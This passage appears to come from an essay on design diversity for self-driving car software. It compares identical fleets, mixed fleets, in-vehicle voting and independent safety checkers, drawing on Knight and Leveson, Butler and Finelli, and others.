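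Operators can't avoid this work by multiplying the versions' failure rates, because that assumes the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together no more than once in a million scenes, engineers need three million representative scenes without a joint failure, as many as they would need to show the same failure rate for a single channel.

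A mixed fleet is also unfair to some passengers. In a fleet running Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, one passenger might get a program that never failed while another gets one that failed in nearly 1% of cases. Once an operator knows which version is safest, it will find the others hard to justify, but installing the safest version everywhere would make the fleet identical again.

### An independent check or a mixed fleet

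Running different programs inside each vehicle prevents more failures than giving different vehicles different programs. The table compares four arrangements of Knight and Leveson's programs, averaged over all possible choices of program. The last two figures are upper limits, because two programs that fail on the same case may give different wrong answers.

| Arrangement | Undetected failures per million cases |
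|---|---|
| One program in every vehicle | 702 |
| A different program in each of 27 equal parts of the fleet | 702 |
| Three programs in each vehicle, with a majority vote | 37 |
| Two programs in each vehicle, which stops if they disagree | 13 |

The mixed fleet has as many failures on average as the identical one, though fewer vehicles fail at the same time. The pair has far fewer failures, but it would also stop the vehicle in about 1,380 cases in which one program was right. The pair therefore needs a safe action to take when its programs disagree.

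Aircraft and railways often have a safe way to respond when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310's wings. If their outputs differed for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to continue safely. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A car on a freeway often has no equally safe response, so a complete second driving system that stops the car at every disagreement could do more harm than good.

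A narrower check avoids many of these stops because it intervenes only when a particular danger is close. It can be a simple controller that can overrule the main software. It should use different sensors or methods where possible, and engineers should derive its requirements separately. Bishop points out that diverse programs still fail together if their common specification is wrong. In San Antonio, for example, two programs built to slow down for deep water would both have driven into it.

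Engineers also have to test the combination again after every change. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects cyberattacks, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but its answers to 784 of the 170,603 test cases went from right to wrong. A camera network that changes in this way may start to fail in situations where the car's laser scanner already fails, which would give the two channels a new joint failure even though the network has improved on average.

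Ghanem proposes testing independence directly by comparing how often a checker misses the main system's own errors with how often it misses errors from another source. Suppose a checker misses 1% of the dangerous scenes that a separate team devised, but 30% of the scenes in which the driving software failed. It would then miss the software's failures thirty times as often as the 1% figure suggests.

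If every car runs the same check, a trigger that defeats both the check and the main system can still affect the whole fleet. A mixed fleet is worthwhile mainly where simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm, for example by blocking the streets of a whole city. Cities can get some of this protection from competing robotaxi companies, without any one developer having to maintain several systems. Uber's plan to use cars from several companies would have a similar effect if their software does not fail in the same scenes.
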